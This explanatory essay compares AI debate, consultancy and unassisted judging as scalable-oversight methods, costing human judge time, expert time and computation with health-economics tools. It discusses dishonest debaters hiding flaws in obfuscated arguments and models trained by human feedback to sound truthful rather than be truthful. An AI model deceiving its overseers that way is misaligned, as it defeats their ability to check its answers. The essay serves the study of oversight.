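# Comparing debate, consultancy and unassisted judging at equal human cost

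## Debate, consultancy and unassisted judging, and who spends time in each

Debate, consultancy and unassisted judging are three ways for a judge to decide which answer to a question is correct when others know more about it. In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In consultancy, one expert argues for an assigned answer, which in most setups is correct half the time, and the judge decides whether to accept it. In unassisted judging, the judge answers without hearing from any expert. The judge and the experts can be people or AI models.

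Researchers usually compare these methods by accuracy, meaning the share of questions on which the judge picks the right answer. Accuracy leaves out the human time each method takes, which differs a lot because a debate between people needs two experts as well as a judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that debate gets 85% of questions right and takes one person-hour per question, counting the judge and both experts, while a judge working alone gets 75% right and takes a quarter of an hour per question. A hundred person-hours is then enough for either 100 debates or 400 solo judgements. Those 400 judgements could cover four times as many questions, or they could put four separate judges on each of the original 100. The two accuracy figures aren't enough to choose between these options, because the choice also depends on what the judgements are for and how much four votes improve on one.

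### Why researchers test these methods

People train AI models partly by rating their outputs, which works only while the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Scalable oversight is the research field that studies what to do when they no longer can. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes it as trying to let a less capable evaluator oversee a more capable model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for this purpose in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The hope is that a debater who lies will face an opponent able to expose the lie, so that the judge can recognise a flaw they could not have found alone.

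The theory behind the proposal is partly a claim about effort, made by analogy with computational complexity. Given optimal debaters, a judge whose own work grows only polynomially with the size of the problem could correctly answer any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomially growing amount of memory and no time limit, and computer scientists believe it is far larger than what such a judge could handle alone. But the model in *AI safety via debate* gives the debaters unlimited computing power and assumes a judge who is limited but never makes mistakes. It therefore treats only the judge's effort as scarce and the debaters' effort as free, which is no longer true when the debaters are people paid by the hour.

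Three studies supply most of the relevant designs. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as the debating experts and as judges, and replaced the experts with GPT-4 in some sessions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used models as experts, and both paid workers and models as judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models in every role.

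Researchers introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people's ratings of a model's outputs become its reward. If the raters can't distinguish true from false, the model may learn only to sound truthful. The consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which also gives the judge the same even starting odds as in a debate. This makes consultancy less realistic, since a real adviser model might well be right more than half the time, and Kenton and colleagues concede that it is probably a weak baseline for that reason. Anyone choosing a method therefore also needs the comparison with unassisted judging.

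### One question, taken through each method

Michael and colleagues print full transcripts of one question handled in different ways. The question is about "The Cool War", a science-fiction story in which a Russian spy named Pashkov and an American colonel have surgery to look like each other, and it is why Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans. The correct answer, A, is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans. Answer B is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans.

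Both debaters have access to the story, which the judge has not read. The judge reads the question and enters a starting probability of 50% for each answer. The debaters then simultaneously write opening statements of up to 750 characters each, of which up to 250 may be verified quotations. The debater for A quotes the Cubans' complaint that a fat little Russian framed them. The debater for B quotes Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favours any disturbance close to the United States. The judge moves to 70% for B, asks A how an ambulance is relevant, and asks B for a longer quotation. After the second pair of speeches, the judge moves to 60% for A and apologises for having misread the first pair "last week". In the third round, A points out that B's scene comes earlier in the story, before Pashkov plants the Cubans' ammunition invoice in a stolen car. B has contested none of it, and the judge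 stops at 99% for A. The debate took six speeches from two experts and three replies from the judge.

A different judge handled the same question in consultancy. The single consultant had to defend B, the wrong answer, with double the space per turn (1,500 characters, 500 of them quotation). The judge had to find the case for A, and so asked what a dishonest advocate would cite for it, requested the first and last 500 characters of the story, and asked whether the Pashkov in the key scene was the real one. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest, but as a detail that someone would have to spin to support A. After eleven speeches and eleven replies, the judge wrongly favored B, at 60%. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts by hand to show debate succeeding where consultancy failed, so the lengths and outcomes illustrate the procedures but not what usually happens.

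Unassisted judging comes in two versions. In one, the judge sees only the question and the two answers, without the source, and has to guess. Khan and colleagues call this judge "naive". Judges in a debate make the same kind of guess when they give their starting probability. In another session on the same question, a judge opened at 60% for A because it seemed "more like a government tactic". In the other version, the judge reads the source story and then answers. The stories that Michael and colleagues used average 27,700 characters, which is about 5,000 words and 20 minutes of reading, assuming 5.5 characters per word including the space and 250 words per minute.

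### The hidden-information task

"The Cool War" comes from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. It serves here as a hidden-information task, in which the experts can read the source text but the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues kept only hard questions, which most readers given 45 seconds with the text had answered incorrectly and every reader given unlimited time had answered correctly. They then cut the four answers to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one.

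The design is appealing because it creates a gap in knowledge even when ordinary students play the expert. The researchers still have an answer key, and because the stories are fiction, the judge can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. Khan and colleagues give further reasons for the design that are specific to models. A judge that already knows the material may disregard the debate, whereas a judge without the text has to rely on it. A long story also contains quotations that make either answer look plausible, while in subjects such as mathematics a model assigned the wrong answer often concedes. Their software checks each quotation against the text and marks whether it matches. Without such a check, the expert defending the wrong answer could invent a different story.

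Kenton and colleagues object that the judge's limitation is artificial. A very capable AI would probably also exceed people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and hiding a text from the judge doesn't reproduce those advantages. The team therefore added tasks in which judge and experts see the same material. The artificial limitation also affects comparisons of human time. If a judge could read the story in 20 minutes, a debate that takes 40 person-minutes uses twice as much human time as reading, and only the experiment's rules stop the judge from reading it. The design makes sense as a stand-in for cases in which the judge couldn't absorb the experts' knowledge in a reasonable time.

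### Where the effort goes

Judge time is the time the judge spends reading, asking questions and deciding. It makes up nearly all the human time in unassisted judging. In an interactive debate or consultancy, the judge also writes a question after each round and reads the replies. Experiments can add paperwork. Khan and colleagues required a written explanation with every judgement, and Michael and colleagues had everyone fill out a feedback form after each session. Someone using these methods outside an experiment might skip both.

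Expert time is the hours that human debaters or consultants spend studying the source and writing arguments. One reading can serve several questions, so the expert time per debate depends partly on how many questions share a text. Michael and colleagues usually had two or three participants read a given story and then argue enough questions about it for each of the others to judge one. At the 20 minutes estimated above, two debaters who read a story for a single question spend 40 person-minutes reading. If they argue four questions about the same story, the reading takes 10 person-minutes per question, or 5 for a lone consultant (again a calculation).

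Participants also wait between turns. In the all-human debates, they could take their turns whenever they logged in, although the organisers set aside weekly hours to keep exchanges close to live. People can do other things during gaps of days, but a judge who returns to a half-forgotten transcript has to spend time recalling the arguments, as the remark about "last week" suggests. The waits are short when models act as the experts. Khan and colleagues report that the first round is ready when the judge arrives and each further round takes 30 to 60 seconds to generate, which implies a total wait of one to two minutes in a three-round interactive session.

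Training and set-up happen once, so the time they take is spread over all the questions that follow. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 workers at $35 an hour and gave each 24 training questions and 24 more as a trial, which works out to 1,440 practice judgements if everyone finished. They kept 21 workers, who each spent another one to two hours learning to state their confidence accurately. Michael and colleagues held regular sessions to review debates that had gone wrong, and took nearly a year to go from first pilots to final results.

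When the experts are models, the work takes computation instead of expert time, and it can take a lot. For each argument in their main tests, Khan and colleagues had a second model choose the most persuasive of 16 drafts. They generated three candidates for every draft needed so that they could discard those outside the word limits. That works out to 48 candidates per argument, or 288 for a three-round debate and 144 for a consultancy, whose arguments are twice as long. Kenton and colleagues estimate that their whole study used about 5 million model calls. Some of the computation in such studies is needed only for measurement, since both teams ran every consultancy twice, once for each answer, while an ordinary user would run one.

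The table sets out which method draws on which kind of effort when the judge is a person.

| Effort | Debate | Consultancy | Unassisted, no source | Unassisted, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's reading | Two experts' arguments | One expert's arguments | Question and answers | The source text |
| Judge's questions | Interactive versions | Interactive versions | None | None |
| Judge's deliberation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
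| Expert study and writing | Two people, or none if models argue | One person, or none if a model argues | None | None |
| Waiting between turns | Interactive versions | Interactive versions | None | None |
| Training and set-up | Judges, interface, any human experts | Judges, interface, any human expert | Little | Little |
| Model computation | If models argue | If a model argues | None | None |

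People can disagree about which of these entries belong in a comparison, since a debater's time matters less to someone who expects AI to supply the debaters.

### Equal rounds, equal words and equal hours

Experimenters do try to make the contest between debate and consultancy fair, and they have equalised several different things in doing so. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop but attached a price to going on. Their judges competed on a leaderboard for the best average score, where the score for one session was

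score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

with p the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t the number of times the judge chose to continue. Under this rule a judge who is 90% confident should pay for another round if it promises even two more percentage points of confidence. The price attaches to a round, though, whether that round takes two minutes or twenty, and the judges drew an hourly wage whatever they scored. Michael and colleagues suspect that the time and effort of another round weighed on their judges as a further cost, one that the rule left out.

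The second thing to equalise is the number of words. In Khan and colleagues' design, a debater gets 150 words per argument and a consultant gets 300, so a full transcript has at most 900 words either way. Michael and colleagues also doubled the consultant's allowance, but this equalised only each round, and the number of rounds could differ. On the Pashkov question, the experts were allowed 4,500 characters over three rounds of debate and 16,500 over eleven rounds of consultancy (calculated from the limits).

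Khan and colleagues also controlled how often the human judge steps in. In their interactive versions, the judge comments between rounds, while in the static versions, the judge reads a finished transcript and decides once. Static debate needs no questioner, but consultancy without questions would be a monologue, so GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in static consultancy. The two static methods therefore require the same number of human interventions, but in consultancy a model does part of the judge's work.

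None of these controls holds person-hours constant. Two debaters who share 900 words may type no more than one consultant does, but two people have had to study the story. Speeches of equal length also don't take equal time to write. Michael and colleagues noticed that the debater defending the wrong answer often took longer, so they held back each speech until both were in to keep the delay from revealing who was lying. When models serve as the experts, most of this time no longer counts as human hours, and a word limit comes closer to equalising what is left, the judge's reading time. Even then, 900 words from two debaters contradicting each other may take more or less thought than 900 words from one advocate, and finding out which would require timing the judge.

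## Which effort should be counted

Before researchers can give debate, consultancy and unassisted judging the same budget, they have to decide what counts toward it. They have four options: count only the judge's time, count every person-hour, add the price of model computation to the person-hours, or spread the cost of training a model over all its later uses. The choice can change which method appears to take the least effort.

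In an invented example, a judge needs 15 minutes to follow either a debate or a consultancy, and 25 minutes to read the source and answer alone. Each human expert, two in a debate and one in a consultancy, spends 30 minutes studying the source and writing arguments. If only the judge's time counts, debate and consultancy both take less time than reading alone. If the experts' time counts too, debate takes 75 minutes and consultancy 45, both more than the 25 minutes for reading alone.

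### Judge time only

The reason for leaving out the experts' hours is that the people arguing in these experiments stand in for future AI. *AI safety via debate* suggested human debaters partly because the language models of 2018 were far from human level in free dialogue. On this view, the debaters' hours are needed only for the experiment, while the judge's hours will still be needed once models do the arguing. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts human time among the most expensive resources in practical oversight.

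Counting only the judge's time is sensible when designing a way to supervise AI, but the judge's time and accuracy depend on how hard the experts work. A debater who spends two extra hours finding the decisive quotation may save the judge ten minutes. Only the judge's ten minutes would count, so a study could make debate appear to take less effort by giving its debaters longer to prepare. The rule is fair to both debate and consultancy only if the experts in each had similar time, and it carries over to AI only if models argue about as well as the people they replace. Researchers can check these conditions by logging the experts' hours and rerunning the experiment with models.

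### Every person-hour

The human experts still did the work, and any debate between people takes up their time. A company that has two engineers argue for and against a design in front of a manager gives up three people's time, and the prospect of better AI doesn't change that. Counting every person-hour also requires no forecast about AI and no conversion between labour and computation.

One objection is that hours aren't interchangeable. If ten people in the world can judge a question and thousands can argue about it, an hour of judging is worth more than an hour of arguing, and adding them up hides this. Another is that on the hidden-information task, this rule tends to favour reading the source, which the judge isn't allowed to do. Reading wins in the invented case because the source takes minutes to read. If it took ten hours, and the two experts already knew it from their daily work,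 debate would win under the same rule.

### Person-hours plus computation

Once models replace the human experts, a count of person-hours leaves out all the arguing. The obvious fix is to price the computation. The figures from Khan and colleagues' study are again $35 an hour for judges, 288 candidate arguments for a debate, and 144 of twice the length for a consultancy. This example assumes that the model reads a 7,000-token story for each candidate (a token is a word or part of one), that a 150-word argument takes 200 tokens, and that computation costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. On these assumptions, the computation costs about $2.30 per debate and $1.30 per consultancy, leaving out the earlier speeches and the second model that ranked the drafts. The table applies the rules to the invented times above.

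| What counts | Debate | Consultancy | Judge reads the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge time only | 15 min | 15 min | 25 min |
| All person-hours, human experts | 75 min | 45 min | 25 min |
| Judge's pay plus computation, model experts | $11 | $10 | $15 |
| The same, with computation ten times dearer | $32 | $22 | $15 |

The last two rows differ only in the price of computation, yet reading the source moves from the most expensive option to the cheapest. The rule's main weakness is that its answer depends on which model argues, when it does so, and how many drafts it writes. A total in dollars goes out of date, but later readers can recalculate it at their own prices if the study also reports token counts.

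It also may not make sense to add money and hours together. A laboratory with a large computing budget and twelve qualified judges can't quickly turn that budget into more judges, so it would want to know separately how much judge time and how much computation a method uses.

### The exchange of July 2024

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found it odd that the study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did not discuss the cost of computation, which seemed to him central to the exercise. He relayed a rough estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. If all the models had similar prices, consultancy would cost 6 to 8 times as much as asking a model the question directly, and debate 8 to 10 times as much. The versions in which the expert chooses which answer to defend would cost 7 to 11 times as much. Generating several drafts would multiply these figures, and so would using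 experts that were larger and more expensive than the judge, as the study did.

If the estimate is right, debate uses between 1 and 1.7 times as much computation as consultancy (8 divided by 8, and 10 divided by 6). That difference is much smaller than the increase from asking directly to using either method. But the estimate is a model's guess at the computation the study used, not a measurement.

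Zachary Kenton replied that he had not thought the estimates through carefully, and that they seemed to concern inference, or running a finished model. His team cared more about using these methods for training, where the cost is spread over everything the trained model does later. A typical user would then sample a single answer, because training is supposed to have made the first answer truthful. One could still run the whole debate at deployment, for monitoring say, but Kenton did not see much advantage in it. He thought one should calculate the cost of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and expected to be better placed to estimate it after the next project. The study had looked only at inference because that was cheap and quick and might be indicative.

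Both have a point, but each applies to a different use of debate. Staging a debate before acting on each answer takes something like Mowshowitz's multiple of the effort every time, while the effort of using debates to train a model is needed only once.

### What amortisation removes

Effort is fixed if people spend it once, however many questions the model later answers. Training judges and building an interface are fixed effort, and in Kenton's view so is most of the debating. Suppose, with invented figures, that people judge 100,000 debates during training at 15 minutes each, for a total of 25,000 hours. If the finished model answers 10 million questions, that is 9 seconds per answer. If it answers 10,000 before someone replaces it, that is two and a half hours per answer. Amortised effort therefore means little without the number of answers, and a developer has to spend the fixed effort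 again whenever a new model needs fresh judgements.

In *AI safety via debate*, amortisation removes the experts' effort from deployment, because at test time the agents can state their answers without running the debate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), a second model still checks the first at deployment, and the user trusts the output as long as the second model raises no objection. This removes the human judge but keeps part of the computation that Mowshowitz was asking about.

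Amortisation does not remove the human judgements that training needs in either scheme. Brown-Cohen and colleagues specify that when a debater needs to know what a person would think of a step, the model predicts it from what it has learned, but when the judge needs to know, a human rater has to answer. The number of human judgements used in training therefore equals the number of times the judge consults a rater. *AI safety via debate* proposed reducing this number further by training a reward predictor, a model that imitates the human judge and decides most debates in their place. The predictor can be weaker than the debaters if judging is easier than debating, so it should need less data. It still has to learn from human judgements, and people have to judge some of the same debates to check how well it matches them.

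Amortisation also doesn't change the ratio of human effort between methods, because developers can spread the effort of training with consultancy or unaided rating over many answers in the same way. If debate needs twice as many judge-hours in training as consultancy, it still needs twice as many after dividing both totals by 10 million answers. The difference per answer does shrink, and a few extra seconds may be worthwhile for even a small improvement in the model. Finding out whether debate produces that improvement requires training models by both methods on equal amounts of human judgement, and a study of inference can only hint at the result.

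### What complexity theory counts

The theory of debate treats the judge's effort separately from the debaters' effort. *AI safety via debate* gives the example of counting the prime numbers up to some limit. Say the limit is about a million. Alice states how many primes there are in total and how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 splits they are disagreeing about a single number. The judge checks some additions and tests one number for primality, while a judge working alone might have to test a million. But Alice and Bob need to know the correct count for every range that comes up, and reducing the judge's work doesn't make those counts any easier to find.

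*AI safety via debate* argues that optimal debaters let a polynomial-time judge settle any PSPACE problem, and compares this with two weaker arrangements. A judge working alone can handle P, the problems solvable in polynomial time. A judge who checks a single expert's written proof can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. This looks like a ranking of unassisted judging, consultancy and debate by what a judge of fixed ability can achieve, although the arguments are presented only as analogies.

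The assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power matters because a dishonest debater may be able to produce, with fairly little effort, a long argument whose flaw is extremely hard to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. An opponent with unlimited computing power would find the flaw, but a real opponent may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say where the argument goes wrong.

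Doubly-efficient debate is an attempt to bound both kinds of effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe each protocol by the running time of an honest debater, the running time of the judge, and the number of human judgements the judge requests. The judge is a short program that can put questions to human raters. The honest side must win more often than not, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

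In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice excludes a study and says that a person would find a clear flaw in its method with probability ¾. If Bob disputes this, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to ¾.

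In the main bounds below, T is the number of steps in the full reasoning, S is the memory it takes, and l is the length of one question to a rater. O(…) means "at most this, up to some constant factor", so O(1) means a limit that doesn't grow with the problem.

| Setting | Honest debater's work | Judge's own work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters always give the same answer | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
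| The same, with cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Raters' answers vary, with cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

In cross-examination, the debaters and judge can question separate copies of a model that can't coordinate their answers, which is easy to arrange with software but impossible with human debaters. K measures sensitivity, in that a small shift in the raters' probabilities shifts the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. The bound on human judgements is useful only when K is well below the square root of T. If every step in a chain of reasoning has to be right, K can be as large as T, which eliminates the saving in human judgements.

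The theorems also require that a careful person could, in principle, check the whole argument step by step. They cover a debater who proposes its own solution, but only if the solution comes with such an argument. The debaters must predict human judgements very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption may overestimate AI systems. In the model, the raters' answers, or the probabilities of those answers, define what is correct, so there is no separate truth for the raters to get wrong.

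*Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's effort more finely, by the number of bits the judge reads. Its central result is that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE/poly (roughly PSPACE, with extra advice allowed for each input length) while the judge reads a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a computation made of s elementary operations, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. With about a million operations this comes to 23 bits, 20 to find the operation that Bob disputes and 3 to check it. The paper's claim that earlier work had not analysed how much effort human oversight takes is a little strong, because doubly-efficient debate had already bounded the number of human judgements, though not the number of bits read. The paper's measure also leaves out the debaters' work. In the example above, Alice has to write down about a million values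 so that the judge can look at three of them, and both debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power.

### From judgements to hours

A constant number of human judgements can still be very large. In the protocol for raters whose answers vary, the judge settles a disputed step by collecting 192d² log 100 answers, where d is 150K rounded up. In the easy case of K = 1, this is about 20 million answers, taking log as the natural logarithm. At a minute each, that is about 330,000 hours for one disputed step. The number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but checking every step once would be quicker for any argument with fewer than 20 million steps. These figures are not a staffing estimate, because the proof only required the number to be fixed, and a computer-checked version of it uses different constants. The protocol also guarantees only that the honest side wins with a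 probability of at least 60%. By calculation, raising that to 95% by majority vote would take about 65 independent repetitions.

Even with a small constant, one judgement can take very different amounts of time. One person would need 33 hours to read a contract with 1,000 clauses that take two minutes each. In a debate, Alice defends the contract, Bob disputes one clause, and a rater decides who is right. The rater needs two minutes if the clause stands on its own, but may need three hours if its meaning depends on dozens of other clauses.

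Suppose that raters get such questions right 80% of the time. A majority vote then needs 13 raters to reach 99%, provided their errors are independent. In both cases the debate came down to one disputed clause, but the judging takes 26 minutes of rater time in the easy case and 39 hours in the hard one. One person could read the whole contract in less than 39 hours, though that single reading would be less reliable.

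Assuming that people err independently is also optimistic. If a clause misleads most people, thirteen of them will mostly agree on the wrong answer, and a dishonest debater has an incentive to steer the argument towards such a clause. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem in slides on doubly-efficient debate.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that judge time and computation can also trade against each other. In its protocol, Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob picks one for closer inspection. Say she claims that most of 99 published papers support some statistical assumption, and puts the number at 66. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, and Bob finds one of them about a quarter of the time by picking at random. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single paper that doesn't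 would overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Bob wins if he can show that her claim is this fragile.

Li and colleagues write ρ for the measure of fragility, which is 4 in the example with 66 papers. If Alice's claims break down through d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each run. With three levels this is 1 in 64, so it takes 191 runs to catch a false claim with 95% probability. Each run can end with one human judgement, so at ten minutes per judgement the runs take 32 hours of human time. Breaking the claims down in full would produce 99³, or about 970,000, claims to judge. Li and colleagues also prove that if a protocol can learn about human judgement only by asking, it cannot improve on the order of ρᵈ queries, which is why they call theirs instance-optimal.

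This lower bound counts Bob's queries and the judge's together. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could reduce the judge's part to a single query on the same problem, but the debaters' running time would then grow in proportion to those 970,000 claims. Under the judge-time rule, doubly-efficient debate does far better because it needs one judgement instead of 191. If computation is counted too, the answer depends on its price and on whether the larger search is feasible, which Li and colleagues doubt for most cases.

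Repeated judging also makes human error more damaging. The protocol assumes that an honest Alice never loses, so one lost run is enough to reject her claim. But if the human judge errs independently in 1% of runs, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 191 runs about 85% of the time. Someone using the protocol with real people would need a rule that tolerates some losses or several judges per run, and either would add hours.

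### An error rate for each human check

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, build the human's mistakes into the theory. Their setup has one model defending a claim and one person checking details of it, which they liken to consultancy. Suppose that a correctly executed check would let a false claim pass with probability at most q, and that the person executes the check correctly with probability at least c. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

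1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Adding checks makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but more likely to reject a true one because of someone's mistake.

The effect is large. Suppose each check has q = ½ and the target is to accept at most 5% of false claims. A person who executes each check correctly 99% of the time needs five passed checks, and the theory guarantees that a true claim has at least a 95% chance of passing, provided the model answers every question adequately. At 80% accuracy, the person needs six passed checks and the guarantee drops to 26% (both calculations use the paper's formulas). Counting only the extra check therefore greatly understates the effect of using a less accurate checker.

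Zhang and colleagues also compare two ways to spend 120 units of human effort checking a claimed product of two matrices. The person can either multiply the matrices directly or run five randomised tests of 24 units each. Each test has at least a 50% chance of exposing a wrong product. The targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

| Use of 120 units of effort | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
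|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five randomised tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five tests meet both targets. But the figures depend on an assumed mental load for each task, which nobody measured on people. If we halve the assumed load of the direct multiplication, it also meets both targets and does better than the five tests on true claims. The example is still useful because it holds human effort fixed and lets the error rates differ, whereas most of the theory bounds the number of judgements and assumes they are right.

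### Whether a second expert is worth the effort

All the rules except judge time count the second debater's effort, so it matters whether one expert would be enough. A classic theorem shows that a polynomial-time judge can verify the answer to any PSPACE problem by questioning a single expert of unlimited power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this fails in general when the answer depends on human judgements that the judge can obtain only by asking. They get around this by using two competing debaters.

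*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to using a single expert for computations of this kind. Such protocols need extra conditions, and Li and colleagues describe two that earlier work has used. Either the result must survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgements, or the judgements must follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is plausible for a conclusion that rests on many independent pieces of evidence, but much less so for a proof or a contract, where one mistake can ruin the whole.

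A conference schedule, the running example used by Zhang and colleagues, shows what the second expert can contribute. Suppose a schedule has to meet 100 requirements and contains one conflict. An organiser who checks requirements at random has a 1% chance of finding the conflict with each check, and needs 299 checks to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. Checking all 100 in order would be quicker. If an opponent has already found the conflict and points to it, the organiser needs only one check. But the opponent has to search the schedule first. If the opponent is a model, the search may take very little human effort, whereas a second person would have to go through the same 100 requirements that the organiser was hoping to avoid checking.

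## How to compare methods at equal cost

Once researchers have settled whose time counts, they can write the cost of answering one question as a sum:

c = J + E + F/N

Here J is the judge time spent on the question, E is the expert time, F is the fixed cost, and N is the number of questions that share that cost. If three judges each spend ten minutes, J is 30 minutes. One can report model spending in a separate column or convert it to time by dividing it by an hourly wage. At $35 an hour, the $2.30 of computation calculated earlier for a debate between models is equivalent to about 4 minutes.

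The last term shrinks as N grows. If a small experiment's whole training cost were divided among only its own questions, almost any new method would look expensive. It is better to report F and N separately so that readers can replace N with the number of questions they expect to have.

The calculations below use one invented example in which fixed cost and model spending are zero. A judge working alone without the source takes 2 minutes and is right 60% of the time. Consultancy takes 10 judge minutes and 20 expert minutes and gets 75% right. Debate takes 12 judge minutes and 40 expert minutes and gets 85% right. The table shows what 60 hours would produce.

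| | Unassisted | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| Judge minutes per question | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Expert minutes per question | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| **60 hours of judge time** | | | |
| Questions answered | 1,800 | 360 | 300 |
| Correct answers | 1,080 | 270 | 255 |
| Gain over a 60% baseline | 0 | 54 | 75 |
| **60 person-hours, judge and experts** | | | |
| Questions answered | 1,800 | 120 | 69 |
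| Correct answers | 1,080 | 90 | 59 |
| Gain over a 60% baseline | 0 | 18 | 17 |

### Correct answers per hour

Counting correct answers per hour is a poor way to compare methods because it ignores wrong answers. Tossing a coin is right half the time and takes no time, so by this measure it would beat every method in the table. Along with the correct answers, the unassisted judge gives 720 wrong ones, and nobody knows which they are.

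One remedy is to count only the accuracy gain over some baseline. The average gain per person-hour is then

(p − p₀) / c

where p is the method's accuracy, p₀ is the baseline's and c is in hours. Against a 60% baseline, debate comes out well ahead if only judge time counts (75 extra correct answers against 54). If all hours count, consultancy is very slightly ahead (18 against about 17).

The choice of baseline implies an assumption about how much harm wrong answers do. Suppose a wrong answer does h times as much harm as a right answer does good, so that a question answered correctly with probability p is worth p − h(1 − p) on average. With h = 1.5 this equals 2.5(p − 0.6), so subtracting a 60% baseline ranks the methods as if a wrong answer did 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the harm and good are equal, the matching baseline is 50%, and guessing again does best, gaining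 180 correct answers in 60 hours, compared with at most 90 for consultancy and 105 for debate. Anyone who reports gain per hour should explain why the chosen baseline suits the use.

### The incremental ratio

Health economists have the same problem when they compare medical treatments that differ in both cost and benefit. Their standard measure is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which is the extra cost of one option over the next best alternative, divided by its extra benefit. Graves, McKinnon and colleagues (2005), in *Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening*, explain why the comparison has to be with the next best alternative and not with doing nothing. In their example, one treatment gains 150 years of life for $145,000 and another gains 250 years for $300,000. The second treatment costs $1,200 per year of life on average, but choosing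 it over the first means paying $155,000 more for 100 more years, or $1,550 per extra year.

The gap between average and marginal cost can be far larger. Graves and colleagues cite a 1975 analysis of testing stool samples for bowel cancer up to six times. The average cost was $2,451 per case found, but going from five tests to six cost $47 million per additional case. They also recalculated an Australian comparison that had used only averages and recommended colonoscopy. They estimated that following this advice would have wasted at least $17 million a year and lost years of life.

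In the invented example, with all hours counted, moving from guessing to consultancy takes 28 more minutes for 15 more points of accuracy, or 3.1 hours per extra correct answer. Moving from consultancy to debate takes 22 more minutes for 10 more points, or 3.7 hours per extra correct answer. Comparing debate directly with guessing would give 3.3 hours, which understates the time needed per extra correct answer in the second step.

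Before calculating these steps, one has to remove the methods that nobody should choose. A method is dominated if another gets more answers right in less time. None of the three is dominated, but a method can also lose to a mixture of two others, which economists call extended dominance. Suppose only judge time counts, and a team debates 60% of its questions, picked at random, and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 60% = 75%, the same as consultancy, but it spends 8 judge minutes per question instead of 10, so consultancy drops out. If everyone's time counts, the same mixture takes 32 minutes per question against consultancy's 30, so consultancy remains an option. The remaining methods make up what *Cost-effectiveness of early detection of breast cancer in Catalonia (Spain)* calls the cost-effectiveness frontier.

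Mixing methods means that some questions get the worse method, just as Graves and colleagues point out that some patients get the worse treatment when treatments are mixed in medicine. This matters little if the judgements are labels for training a model and only the average counts. It matters more if each answer decides something for a particular person, who might reasonably object to getting the two-minute judgement.

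### When debate is worth the extra time

To choose between consultancy and debate, we need to know how much time a correct answer is worth. Call this λ, the number of person-hours someone would give up to have one more question answered correctly. Debate is worth its extra time if

λ × 0.10 > 22 minutes

which means λ has to be more than 220 minutes, or about 3.7 person-hours. If a wrong answer later takes five hours to discover and put right, λ is about 5 and debate pays off. In general the break-even value is the extra time divided by the extra accuracy, so it is the same number as the incremental ratio. By the same reasoning, consultancy is the best choice when λ lies between 3.1 and 3.7 hours, and guessing is best below that. With only judge time counted, consultancy has already dropped out, and debate beats guessing once a correct answer is worth more than 40 judge minutes.

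*A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* recommends working with the difference instead of the ratio. This is the incremental net benefit:

λΔp − Δc

where Δp is the extra accuracy and Δc the extra time. With λ at 5 hours, debate's net benefit over consultancy is 30 minutes minus 22, or 8 minutes per question. The difference avoids a confusion that arises when ratios turn negative, which *Cost-effectiveness of chronic fatigue self-management versus usual care* gives as its reason for using it. Suppose debate turned out 5 points more accurate than consultancy and 10 minutes quicker. The ratio would be −3.3 hours. If debate were 5 points less accurate and 10 minutes slower, the ratio would also be −3.3 hours, although the first result makes debate clearly better and the second makes it clearly worse.

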